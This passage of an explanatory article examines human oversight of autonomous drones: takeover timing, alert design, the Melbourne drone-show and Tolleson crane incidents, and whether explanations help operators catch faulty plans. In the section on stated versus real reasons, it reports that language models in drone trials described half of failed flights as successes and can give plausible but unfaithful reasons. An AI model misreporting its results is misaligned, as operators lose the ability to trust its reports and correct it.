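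| Pilots who gave a command | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean time to open a possible response | 74 s | 25 s | 60 s | 17 s |
| Mean time from there to a command | 10 s | 7 s | 13 s | 8 s |
| Mean total time to the first command | 78 s | 43 s | 67 s | 34 s |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each average covers a different set of pilots, between two and ten of them.)

Without the assistant, most pilots never noticed the battery fault. The average times exclude pilots who didn't respond, which makes the unaided pilots look faster than they were. In bad weather, unaided pilots took 43 seconds longer than those with the assistant to open a response, but only about 5 seconds longer to give a command after that, so the delay was mostly in noticing the problem and working out what it was.

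The pilots' ratings straight after each trial did not reflect this. They scored their situation awareness at 27.3 out of 46 with the assistant and 27.4 without it. When they later rated each version of the control station, they agreed more strongly that the one with the assistant gave them enough awareness to handle unplanned events (4.7 out of 5, against 4 without). But they still agreed on average about the version without it, although most had missed the battery fault. People can't report a fault they never saw, so such ratings are a poor way to judge whether a pilot is ready to take over.

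The study was exploratory and tested the assistant under favorable conditions. The researchers scripted the assistant's messages, so it never raised a false alarm or gave a wrong recommendation. All but one pilot followed its recommendations in both events, and they might have followed a wrong one just as readily.

### Why better automation makes a rescue harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the system and mental skill to diagnose the fault, and both fade without use.

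The operator also lacks a current picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A drone pilot who receives an alert has to build that picture in seconds. Researchers call this lack of awareness the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can affect even a person whose official role is to monitor the drone and intervene.

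Improving the automation makes the problem worse. When a drone goes from needing help on every tenth flight to every thousandth, its pilot gets almost no practice at taking over. The remaining faults also tend to be ones the designers didn't foresee. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Taking over one task can also make a person worse at another. In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance, Workload* (2025), 20 students used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while software handled alarms, radio settings and fuel pumps. In most of the six-minute trials, the software stopped handling one or more of these tasks for one to three minutes in total. As failures became more frequent and affected more tasks, workload rose, trust fell and steering got worse, though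 not at every step. The students had just practised doing everything by hand for at least half an hour, so they were better prepared than a pilot would be after months of uneventful shifts.

The same paper cites a simulated lunar landing in which pilots got better at identifying failures as failures became more common. Drone services could apply this finding cheaply by regularly giving pilots simulated faults, including some that trigger no alert. Such practice might have helped the Wing pilots who missed a weather change.

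### What an alert should tell the operator

Suppose a drone is struggling in strong wind at high altitude, and its camera shows a mountain ahead. An operator who looks only at the picture may make the drone climb to avoid the mountain, but the right response is to descend, because the wind is stronger higher up.

*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen et al., 2024) tested whether a better alert would help in cases like this. The 400 participants, recruited online, did not need to have flown a drone before. Each watched ten videos in which a simulated drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then ran into trouble. A ten-second takeover request followed, after which the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six responses, such as "go down" or "land immediately".

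| Takeover request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% |
| Beep, with the relevant icons highlighted | 51.3% |
| Beep, highlighted icons and a spoken sentence giving the cause | 57.3% |

Short phrases such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" took about a second less to say than full sentences but worked no better. People were slower when each icon was highlighted only as the voice mentioned it.

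Participants blamed a lack of time for only about 3% of their responses. They mostly answered in time, but often wrongly. In five of the 20 scenarios, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path, and many people chose to land at once even though another icon showed that landing there was impossible. The alert had drawn attention only to the damage. A good alert should also point out anything that rules out the obvious remedy, such as the fact that landing is impossible.

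Gundappa and colleagues left these scenarios, and others with unclear landing options, out of their statistical tests, reasoning that participants had noticed the problem and then chosen badly. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of attention, but it makes the alert look more useful for takeovers than it was. Trained pilots would presumably choose better than these participants.

Reaction time measures only part of a takeover, because people given less warning can respond faster but perform worse. In a driving study that Gundappa and colleagues cite, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven but drove less well afterwards.

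### Stepping in too late, or when the drone was coping

Operators can also intervene when they should have left the drone alone. In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), participants watched an autonomous system on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects real equipment to a simulation. They could trigger an emergency landing as the researchers disturbed the system by varying amounts. The strength of the disturbance significantly affected whether participants triggered a landing, but didn't notably affect how quickly they reacted. The researchers infer that people intervene when the risk they perceive crosses an implicit threshold.

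A drone's motion can mislead an operator about when to take over. A drone that lurches in a gust may be correcting well, and an operator who judges by motion will tend to land it unnecessarily. The same operator will tend to react too late to a failing battery, because the drone can fly smoothly until it drops.

The right threshold for landing depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that failing to land a drone in real trouble does nine times as much harm as landing one that could have kept flying safely, and that landing always prevents the greater harm. Landing then makes sense whenever the chance of real trouble exceeds 10%. But over a river, landing destroys the drone whether or not it was in trouble, so the command is worth giving only if it protects someone. An operator therefore needs to know what is underneath the drone as well as how it is flying.

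Software that blocks unsafe commands wouldn't prevent most of these needless interventions, because an emergency landing on clear ground violates no safety limit. The landing could still end a search a minute before the drone would have found someone.

### Melbourne, July 2023: 36 seconds over the wharf

On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 small drones from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands for a light show over the harbour, and 427 of them ended up in the water. In *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the timeline below from a recording of the pilot's screen.

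| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| About 18:30:35 | The screen shows a wind of 9.9 m/s, above the drones' limit of 8 |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm leaves the launch area automatically, with more than 100 drones already out of position |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position but hasn't selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone |
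| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The wind speed was in the top right corner of the screen the whole time, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew that the display existed. A software update had added it, and the company gave no formal training on the update. The display did not alert them when the wind passed the limit. The pilot could see that drones were out of position, but the software showed those errors in blue, the colour for problems that need only monitoring.

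The pilot's first command came 68 seconds after the wind readout passed the limit, about as long as NASA's unaided pilots took. By then the pilot had no good options. The readout reached 18.5 m/s as the swarm moved over the harbour, and the motors weren't strong enough to hold position in that wind. Ordering all the drones to return would probably have caused many collisions, because they had no sensors for avoiding each other, and ordering them to land would have put them in the water.

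The useful window was the 36 seconds between the first reading above the limit and the swarm's departure, when the drones were still above the wharf. A command to land there might have saved many of them, though some would probably have collided in the wind. Even with an alert, a pilot who took 34 seconds, the average for NASA's assisted pilots in bad weather, would have had two seconds to spare. The software should have kept the swarm over the wharf until someone confirmed that it could leave. The company has since added several go/no-go points to its launch sequence.

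The pilot had a much better opportunity before launch. The last wind reading on the ground, taken 13 minutes before launch, was 7 m/s, and the pilot had pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show. The company's wind plan allowed the crew to measure it with a single test drone, but the pilot didn't know this, and it wasn't on the crew's checklists. The pilot had also spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show away from a boat's mast, which the ATSB thinks would take someone familiar with the process about five minutes. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch.

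The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alert. It didn't list the missing alert as a cause, because it couldn't tell whether an alert would have worked for a crew who didn't know about the readout. The ATSB is now investigating another Australian show, at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, where 89 drones were lost when they hit the water or the ground.

### Arizona, October 2025: a crane on the route

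On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports (2025), a site that reproduces US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, carries the factual report on the first collision. Amazon's ground crews did a rooftop scan of the area twice a day, and the scan at 06:58 found no obstructions. The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan wasn't due until around midday. The crane was about 197 feet high when the drones hit it, and the planned route was at about 200 feet.

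The first drone left at 09:47:24, and its recorded data end at 09:49:03, close to the crane and about 1.25 miles from the start, so it must have averaged at least 20 m/s. The table uses the response-distance formula with that speed and the same braking as before (5 m/s²).

| Delay before braking | Distance to stop from 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s (onboard reaction) | 44 m |
| 5 s | 140 m |
| 34 s (NASA's pilots in bad weather, with the assistant) | 720 m |
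| 67 s (the same, without the assistant) | 1,380 m |

The drone flew its final eastward leg for 55 seconds, or about 1,100 m at this speed. A pilot alerted to the crane when the leg began could have stopped the drone, but one who had to notice the problem unaided would probably have been too late. A crane's thin boom is hard to see on video from a kilometre away. If it became recognisable at 300 m, the pilot had 15 seconds at most. These estimates are generous, because the drone has wings and may not brake as hard as a small multirotor. Turning or climbing might have been quicker than stopping, but the pilot would still have had to see the crane first.

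The report establishes that the crane stood on the route for almost two hours, and that nothing in the company's procedure prompted anyone to check the route during that time. It doesn't describe what a remote supervisor could see or why the drone failed to avoid the crane by itself.

The second collision was much easier to prevent. According to the other factual report on NTSB Reports (2025), the second drone took off at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. Pausing departures would have saved it. That is the simplest command a fleet supervisor has, and giving it didn't require knowing about the crane. The unexplained loss of a drone should be reason enough to keep others off the same route, and software can apply that rule without waiting for a person to notice.

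### When no command can get through

However alert they are, operators can't take over a drone once the link is lost. In Melbourne, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds, as some were trying to hold position, some to return and others to land. From then on, only their onboard software could change what they did. Australia's aviation regulator had required the company to have a suitable failsafe for a lost link as a condition of its approval, but a failsafe can't keep a drone on course in wind too strong for its motors.

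Before take-off, a crew has to decide how many seconds without a signal count as a lost link. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 30 m during a three-second timeout. A much longer timeout would leave the drone flying its old instructions with nobody able to change them, but a much shorter one would make it abandon its search at every brief dropout.

The crew also has to set a battery reserve that covers the whole response. Suppose a drone is 1.5 km away and a headwind slows it to 5 m/s on the way home. It needs five minutes for the flight, plus perhaps a minute to hover in case the link returns and a minute to land. That is 28% of a 25-minute battery. With a 20% reserve, the drone would come down about 300 m short of home.

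The best response to a lost link can change during a flight. A drone behind a ridge might first retrace its route to where it last had a signal, since that path was clear a few minutes earlier. A drone over a crowd should move away before landing. If several drones might lose their links together, each needs its own return height or a staggered start so that they don't all converge on the same point. Nearby helicopter crews also need to know the plan, because nobody will be able to move the drones out of their way.

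Preset responses need testing because they can fail badly. In Oregon in February 2025, Amazon tested an automatic function called Safe Contingent Land. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering aircraft. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the event as a collision with terrain or an object and records substantial damage to the aircraft.

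Two months earlier, two of the company's drones had crashed in testing because their laser sensors mistook rain for the ground. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) explains that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, and that the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up. A fall from that height takes about three and a half seconds, so no operator could have helped. An irreversible automatic action should require at least two independent sensors to agree.

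### Taking control through a digital twin

One proposed remedy is to give the remote operator a better picture before anything goes wrong by using digital twins, which are computer models of real objects or places updated with live data. *AITL-WING-HITL* (Kuru, Worthington and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that uses data from an air-traffic tracking network to build twins of the aircraft in an area. One operator can watch several autonomous drones in that area and take control when a drone meets something too complicated or unusual for its software. The operator steers with a force-sensitive controller called the WING (unrelated to the delivery company), which can command movement and rotation in every direction.

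In principle, this should shorten the slowest part of a takeover. An operator who already has a view of the drone and the traffic around it doesn't have to assemble one from a map and several camera feeds. A precise controller could also help with the manual skill that Bainbridge worried about, although the operator would still need practice with it.

Kuru and colleagues tested the controller with participants and drew the broad conclusion that people and autonomous drones can work together on the platform with "high-performance, synergistic task execution". Several of the paper's authors work for the companies that supply the controller and the traffic network. Controlling a drone well while already steering it also doesn't show that an operator can take over well. A more convincing trial would surprise operators with a fault after an hour of quiet monitoring, give half of them an ordinary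 screen, and compare how many in each group send the right command in time.

A twin also shows only what is in its data. A twin of air traffic would not have included the crane in Tolleson unless someone had added it, and a twin would have helped in Melbourne only if it had displayed the wind in a way the pilot noticed. When the link fails, the twin can show only the drone's last known position or a predicted one.

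### Which decisions a person can take over

A person can take over a decision if there is enough time for every step and a command will still work after the last one. The times below are approximate, and for the longer ones the operator also needs an alert.

| Situation | Time before harm | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| A gust tips the drone | Under a second | The autopilot |
| A branch appears 20 m ahead at 10 m/s | About 2 s | Automatic braking |
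| The link fails | Varies | The preset response |
| Wind passes the limit above the launch site | Perhaps half a minute | Software stops the drones from leaving, and a person decides whether to land them |
| A drone disappears on a delivery route | Minutes, until the next one arrives | Software pauses departures, and a person decides when to resume |
| Smoke is closing in on the search area | Minutes | A person |
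| A battery drains too fast | Minutes | A person, with an automatic return at a set reserve |
| A warm shape might be a survivor | Minutes, if the drone can hover safely | A person |

In the middle rows, the software takes a first step that a person can easily undo. A needless stop delays the start of the show, but the company may lose the fleet if the software waits for a person who hasn't noticed the wind.

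The slower decisions also need a default in case nobody answers. NASA's pilots had minutes to deal with the battery fault, but without the assistant, eight out of ten gave no command. The drone should turn back when it reaches its battery reserve, whether or not anyone has noticed that the battery is failing.

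## Do a drone's explanations improve oversight?

The drone follows a preset default if nobody answers. An operator who does answer has to judge whether the drone's plan is sound, often within a minute and from kilometres away. Designers add explanations to help operators judge, but an explanation can also make them more likely to accept a bad plan.

### What, why, what next and how sure

"Explainability" covers at least four kinds of information. Suppose a drone that is searching a lakeshore leaves its planned route.

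| What the operator wants to know | What the screen might show | A mistake this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone is doing | "Drone 3 has left its route and is circling the reed bed" | The drone is in another team's area |
| Why | "Thermal camera detected a warm shape in the reeds" | The warm shape is a rescuer |
| What it will do next | "Descend to 15 m, take a picture, resume route in two minutes" | A power line crosses the reeds at 20 m |
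| How sure the software is | "60% likely to be a person" | A weak detection is about to change the whole search |

An ordinary status display already shows what a drone is doing, so the dispute is mostly about whether explaining more than that improves oversight. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) uses a common scale whose three levels are the software's purpose, its reasoning, and its predicted outcome. The paper treats confidence separately, because a probability doesn't show how the software reached its advice.

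### The stated reason and the real one

A *plausible* explanation sounds right to the person reading it, but only a *faithful* one reports what actually caused the action. Suppose a drone turns back from a ravine because its battery is low, but the screen shows strong wind as the reason. The operator finds this plausible, waits for the wind to drop, and sends the drone in again with even less charge.

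One way to test an explanation's faithfulness is to change the stated cause and see whether the decision changes. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, describe such a test for software that detects cyberattacks on drones. They rank the inputs by their contribution to the decision according to the explanation, replace the top ones with values from other records, and measure how far the software's probability for its original decision falls. The larger the fall, the more those inputs mattered. If the probability falls only from 90% to 88%, the explanation is wrong about which inputs mattered.

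An explanation drawn from a decision log is more likely to be faithful to how the drone made its decision. In the Notre Dame model of supervised drones, Agrawal and colleagues store the information and rationale behind each autonomous decision, so that software can later produce a readable explanation. If the log records that the battery fell below 25% and that this triggered the return rule, the explanation is faithful, but it may be incomplete. A log can record that a detection scored 0.8 against a threshold of 0.7 without recording why the vision software gave a piece of driftwood that score.

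Unlike a log, a language model can turn the same records into a clear sentence and answer follow-up questions. But it can also write a convincing reason that had no part in the decision. In the DroneServer trials, models reported half of the failed flights as successes, so their explanations of *why* something happened deserve at least as much suspicion. Reasons that a model writes before the decision, and that later stages of the software use, are more likely to have caused it than reasons written afterwards. It is probably safest to let the model phrase the explanation and to show the logged values beside it.

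### A planner that explains itself by its own rules

The German Aerospace Center has proposed a planner for drone swarms that uses the same rules to make decisions and explain them. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes the planner, which uses fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. For example, a 70% battery might count as partly "sufficient" and partly "limited". Under one example rule, the planner postpones a task if the risk is high and the task's priority is low.

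Suppose "high risk" is true to degree 0.8 and "low priority" to degree 0.6. Under a common convention, a rule that requires both conditions applies with strength 0.6, the lower of the two values. The planner combines this rule with the others and converts the result into a recommendation. It can then correctly report "high risk and low priority" as the reason.

The design also includes reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The learning may adjust numbers, such as where "high risk" begins or how much a rule counts, but not the rules themselves. This keeps the explanation faithful but doesn't guarantee that the operator will understand it. If training moved the start of "high risk" from gusts of 12 m/s to gusts of 8 m/s, the screen would show "high risk" in weather that a pilot considers moderate. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose limiting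 the learning and regularly checking the explanations.

The paper proposes an architecture, some example rules and an evaluation plan, but reports no working planner, simulation results or tests with operators. In a follow-up, *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) argue that designers should build in reasons and confidence figures from the start. They don't report a built planner or an operator test either.

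### When two drones explain themselves at once

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), of the Notre Dame group, first tested explanations on 26 students. Of these, 83% couldn't understand or validate all the events that happened at the same time. So the team changed the display to show a short label next to each drone, such as mist detected and flying lower, and to open a detailed box with pictures only when the drone's confidence was low.

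They then showed five recordings, each about 90 seconds long, to two groups. The 78 crowd workers each watched one recording, and the seven people with drone experience watched all five. Three of the recordings contained a planted error, such as a drone tracking an object it had mistaken for a person.

When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the crowd workers understood both with short explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. With about 16 viewers per recording, the difference is only two or three people, so this is only weak evidence that detailed explanations reduce understanding. When a drone mistook an object for a person, five of the seven experienced viewers believed it.

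Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. The 2021 study clearly found people following wrong advice, but every recording included explanations, so it couldn't show that the explanations were to blame. The viewers may also have been unable to tell what the object was, since ten of the 15 comments about things being hard to recognise on video concerned that recording.

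In one recording, a drone reported mist that wasn't there. The display treated that drone as confident, so it left out the detailed evidence. A rule that shows evidence only for uncertain decisions will hide it whenever the software is confident but wrong.

### How approval can rise while safety falls

Whether explanations appear to improve oversight can depend on what researchers count. In an invented example, an operator reviews 100 plans, 10 of which are faulty. Without explanations, the operator rejects 6 faulty plans and 9 sound ones. With explanations, the operator rejects 5 faulty plans and 2 sound ones, so correct decisions rise from 87 to 93, but the operator approves one more faulty plan.

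| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 85 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 87 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Sound plans approved | 81 of 90 (90%) | 88 of 90 (98%) |
| Faulty plans rejected | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Faulty plans among those approved | 4 of 85 (4.7%) | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Bias (c) | −0.5 | −1.0 |

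Approval rises by eight percentage points, with seven more sound plans and one more faulty plan approved out of 100. Accuracy still rises by six points because sound plans outnumber faulty ones nine to one, and the additional correct approvals outweigh the additional mistake.

The last two measures come from signal detection theory. If H is the share of sound plans that the operator approves and F the share of faulty ones, then

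d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling sound plans from faulty ones, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to approve. Here even d′ improves. Only the count of faulty plans rejected, the share of faults among approved plans and the bias reveal the problem.

The explanations prevent seven needless rejections but lead to one more faulty plan being approved, so they do net harm if approving a faulty plan is more than seven times as bad as rejecting a sound one. It clearly is if a needless rejection means a minute of replanning and a faulty plan means flying into a wire near rescuers.

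### Experiments that count decisions

Much of the research on drone explanations couldn't detect this pattern because it collects opinions. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots watched recorded flights and chose the control system they preferred. The Košice students also rated explanations but didn't approve any moves.

Nguyen and colleagues did measure decisions, by having 57 participants with some experience of AI review 20 of the attack-detection software's verdicts after the event. Six of the verdicts were wrong, and the study was designed so that the software's stated confidence didn't indicate which. One group saw only the verdicts, another had a dashboard of charts and figures, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence. Everyone answered before using the tool and again afterwards.

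| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Correct first answers kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. But the software was right 70% of the time, so someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have done about as well as the chatbot group. If each answer was a yes or no to the verdict, the averages imply that people accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts with no explanation, 4.2 with the dashboard and 4.8 with the chatbot. The whole gain in accuracy would then have come from accepting more of the correct verdicts.

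The chatbot's result is more worrying because people found it slightly more useful and trusted it slightly more. But the statistical tests compared all three groups together, so they don't establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. The figures for how often people kept a correct answer are also based on at most six verdicts per person. And reviewing an attack afterwards is a different job from supervising a search, and allows more time to think.

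The study by Tatasciore and colleagues is larger and closer to mission planning. In it, 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing which of two uncrewed land, sea or air vehicles to send. Software recommended one and was wrong a quarter of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and the effects it had predicted for conditions such as rain, so a student who read carefully could find the software's mistakes.

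With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, compared with 86% with the basic display, and decided about a second faster. But they rejected about the same share of the wrong ones, 73% compared with 72%.

About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These labels were accurate, since the software was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident. Students used the labels but got no net benefit from them. They caught 74% of the wrong recommendations marked with lower confidence and only 64% of those marked with high confidence, so even an accurate confidence figure makes the rare confident mistake harder to catch.

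### The attention that reading costs

An operator reading about one drone isn't watching the others. In the 2021 study, more than 80% of the crowd workers checked the video, or wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20% checked both videos when two drones reported events at once. One experienced viewer wrote, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone".

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, measured how much time extra information adds to a decision, using a similar vehicle-choice task and 142 students. Correct decisions took 17.8 seconds on average with extra information on the screen and 14.2 without it, a difference of six minutes over 100 plans. However, the most detailed display took less time than the intermediate one (15.7 seconds against 19.9), probably because it used simple symbols to show how each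 score came about. The intermediate display gave only the final scores, which left people to work out the rest.

Letting operators decide how much explanation to read hasn't helped so far. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose on each mission whether to see the software's reasoning. They asked for it on 41% of missions, more often on those they found difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

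### Understanding and unearned trust

Supporters of explanations argue that people can't correct what they don't understand. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' river-rescue scenarios, for example, a drone has found someone in the water and must decide whether to call for another drone with a flotation device. It compares the delivery time with the expected arrival of the rescue boat. If the screen shows only "no flotation device requested", the commander has little basis for judging the decision. If it adds "boat expected in three minutes", a commander who knows that the boat has stalled can correct the figure at once.

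Responsibility is also part of the case for explanations. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, point out that being morally responsible for a crash requires both understanding the situation and having some influence over it. In their experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. When the software left them only one response to choose, they made better decisions but felt less responsible for a crash and less knowledgeable about it. An explanation can provide the understanding, but it can't make someone responsible if all they can do is approve the drone's choice.

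Some experiments also support explanations. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes experiments in which people with more information accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. The 2025 study of optional explanations found that fuller displays did not improve accuracy, but when its researchers pooled their experiments on the vehicle-choice task, those displays improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload.

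Sceptics reply that fluent explanations make people trust software whether or not it is reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' explanations make their advice seem more credible, and cites earlier research in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when mentally overloaded. Rescue commanders can be in that state during a difficult operation. Operators need *calibrated* trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the software is. Too little trust wastes time on needless checks, as *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* notes, and too much makes operators less vigilant. A display doesn't improve calibration if it raises trust equally in good and bad plans.

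Explanations also can't help when the software misses a person altogether, because there is then no decision to explain.

Much of the disagreement probably stems from differences in how easily the operator can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An operator can check "Warm shape in the reeds" against the picture beside it in a few seconds. "Terrain and behaviour patterns favour the northern valley" may be excellent reasoning, but an operator with a minute to spare can only decide whether to believe it. The vehicle-choice results suggest that even a checkable explanation isn't enough if people don't check it. A design could make them check, for example by asking the operator what the picture shows before revealing the software's answer.

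### A test with planted faults

A good experiment would test trained rescue pilots in a simulated search. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a strong reason for this. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four didn't, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Crowd workers with nothing at stake may accept the system's answers without checking them. But experience doesn't always prevent automation bias, as the Notre Dame viewers showed.

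The pilots would approve or reject plans with one of four displays:

- plain status only: position, battery, route and camera picture
- status, with reasons taken directly from the decision log
- status, with reasons written by a language model
- status, with the same written reasons shown only after the pilot has given a first answer

The plain display is essential for measuring what the explanations add. The 2021 study didn't have one, so it couldn't show this. If the log helps pilots catch faults and the written reasons don't, the sceptics are right about fluent explanations but wrong about explanations in general.

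Some of the planted faults should be visible in the explanation, such as a search on the wrong side of the river. Others should come with a coherent but false reason, and a few should produce no alert, as when the software misses a person in plain view. Faults should also be rare in some sessions, because pilots who expect one plan in four to be bad will read more carefully than they would at work.

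Each plan needs a deadline, perhaps ten seconds in some sessions and a minute in others. Test beds for this already exist. Faas and colleagues gave people seven seconds per emergency. In *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making*, people supervised a simulated drone whose obstacle avoidance failed a quarter of the time. They had to choose a direction before seeing the drone's choice, while their eye movements were tracked. Eye tracking could also show whether pilots check the camera picture or only read the text.

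The main results should be how many faulty plans pilots approve and how many sound plans they reject, reported separately, along with missed events and the time per decision. Ratings of trust and clarity can come last. Researchers would need nearly 400 faulty plans per display, or about 40 pilots who each see ten, to distinguish reliably between pilots who catch 60% of faults and pilots who catch 50%. They would need somewhat more if each pilot used only one display, because a careless pilot tends to miss several faults.
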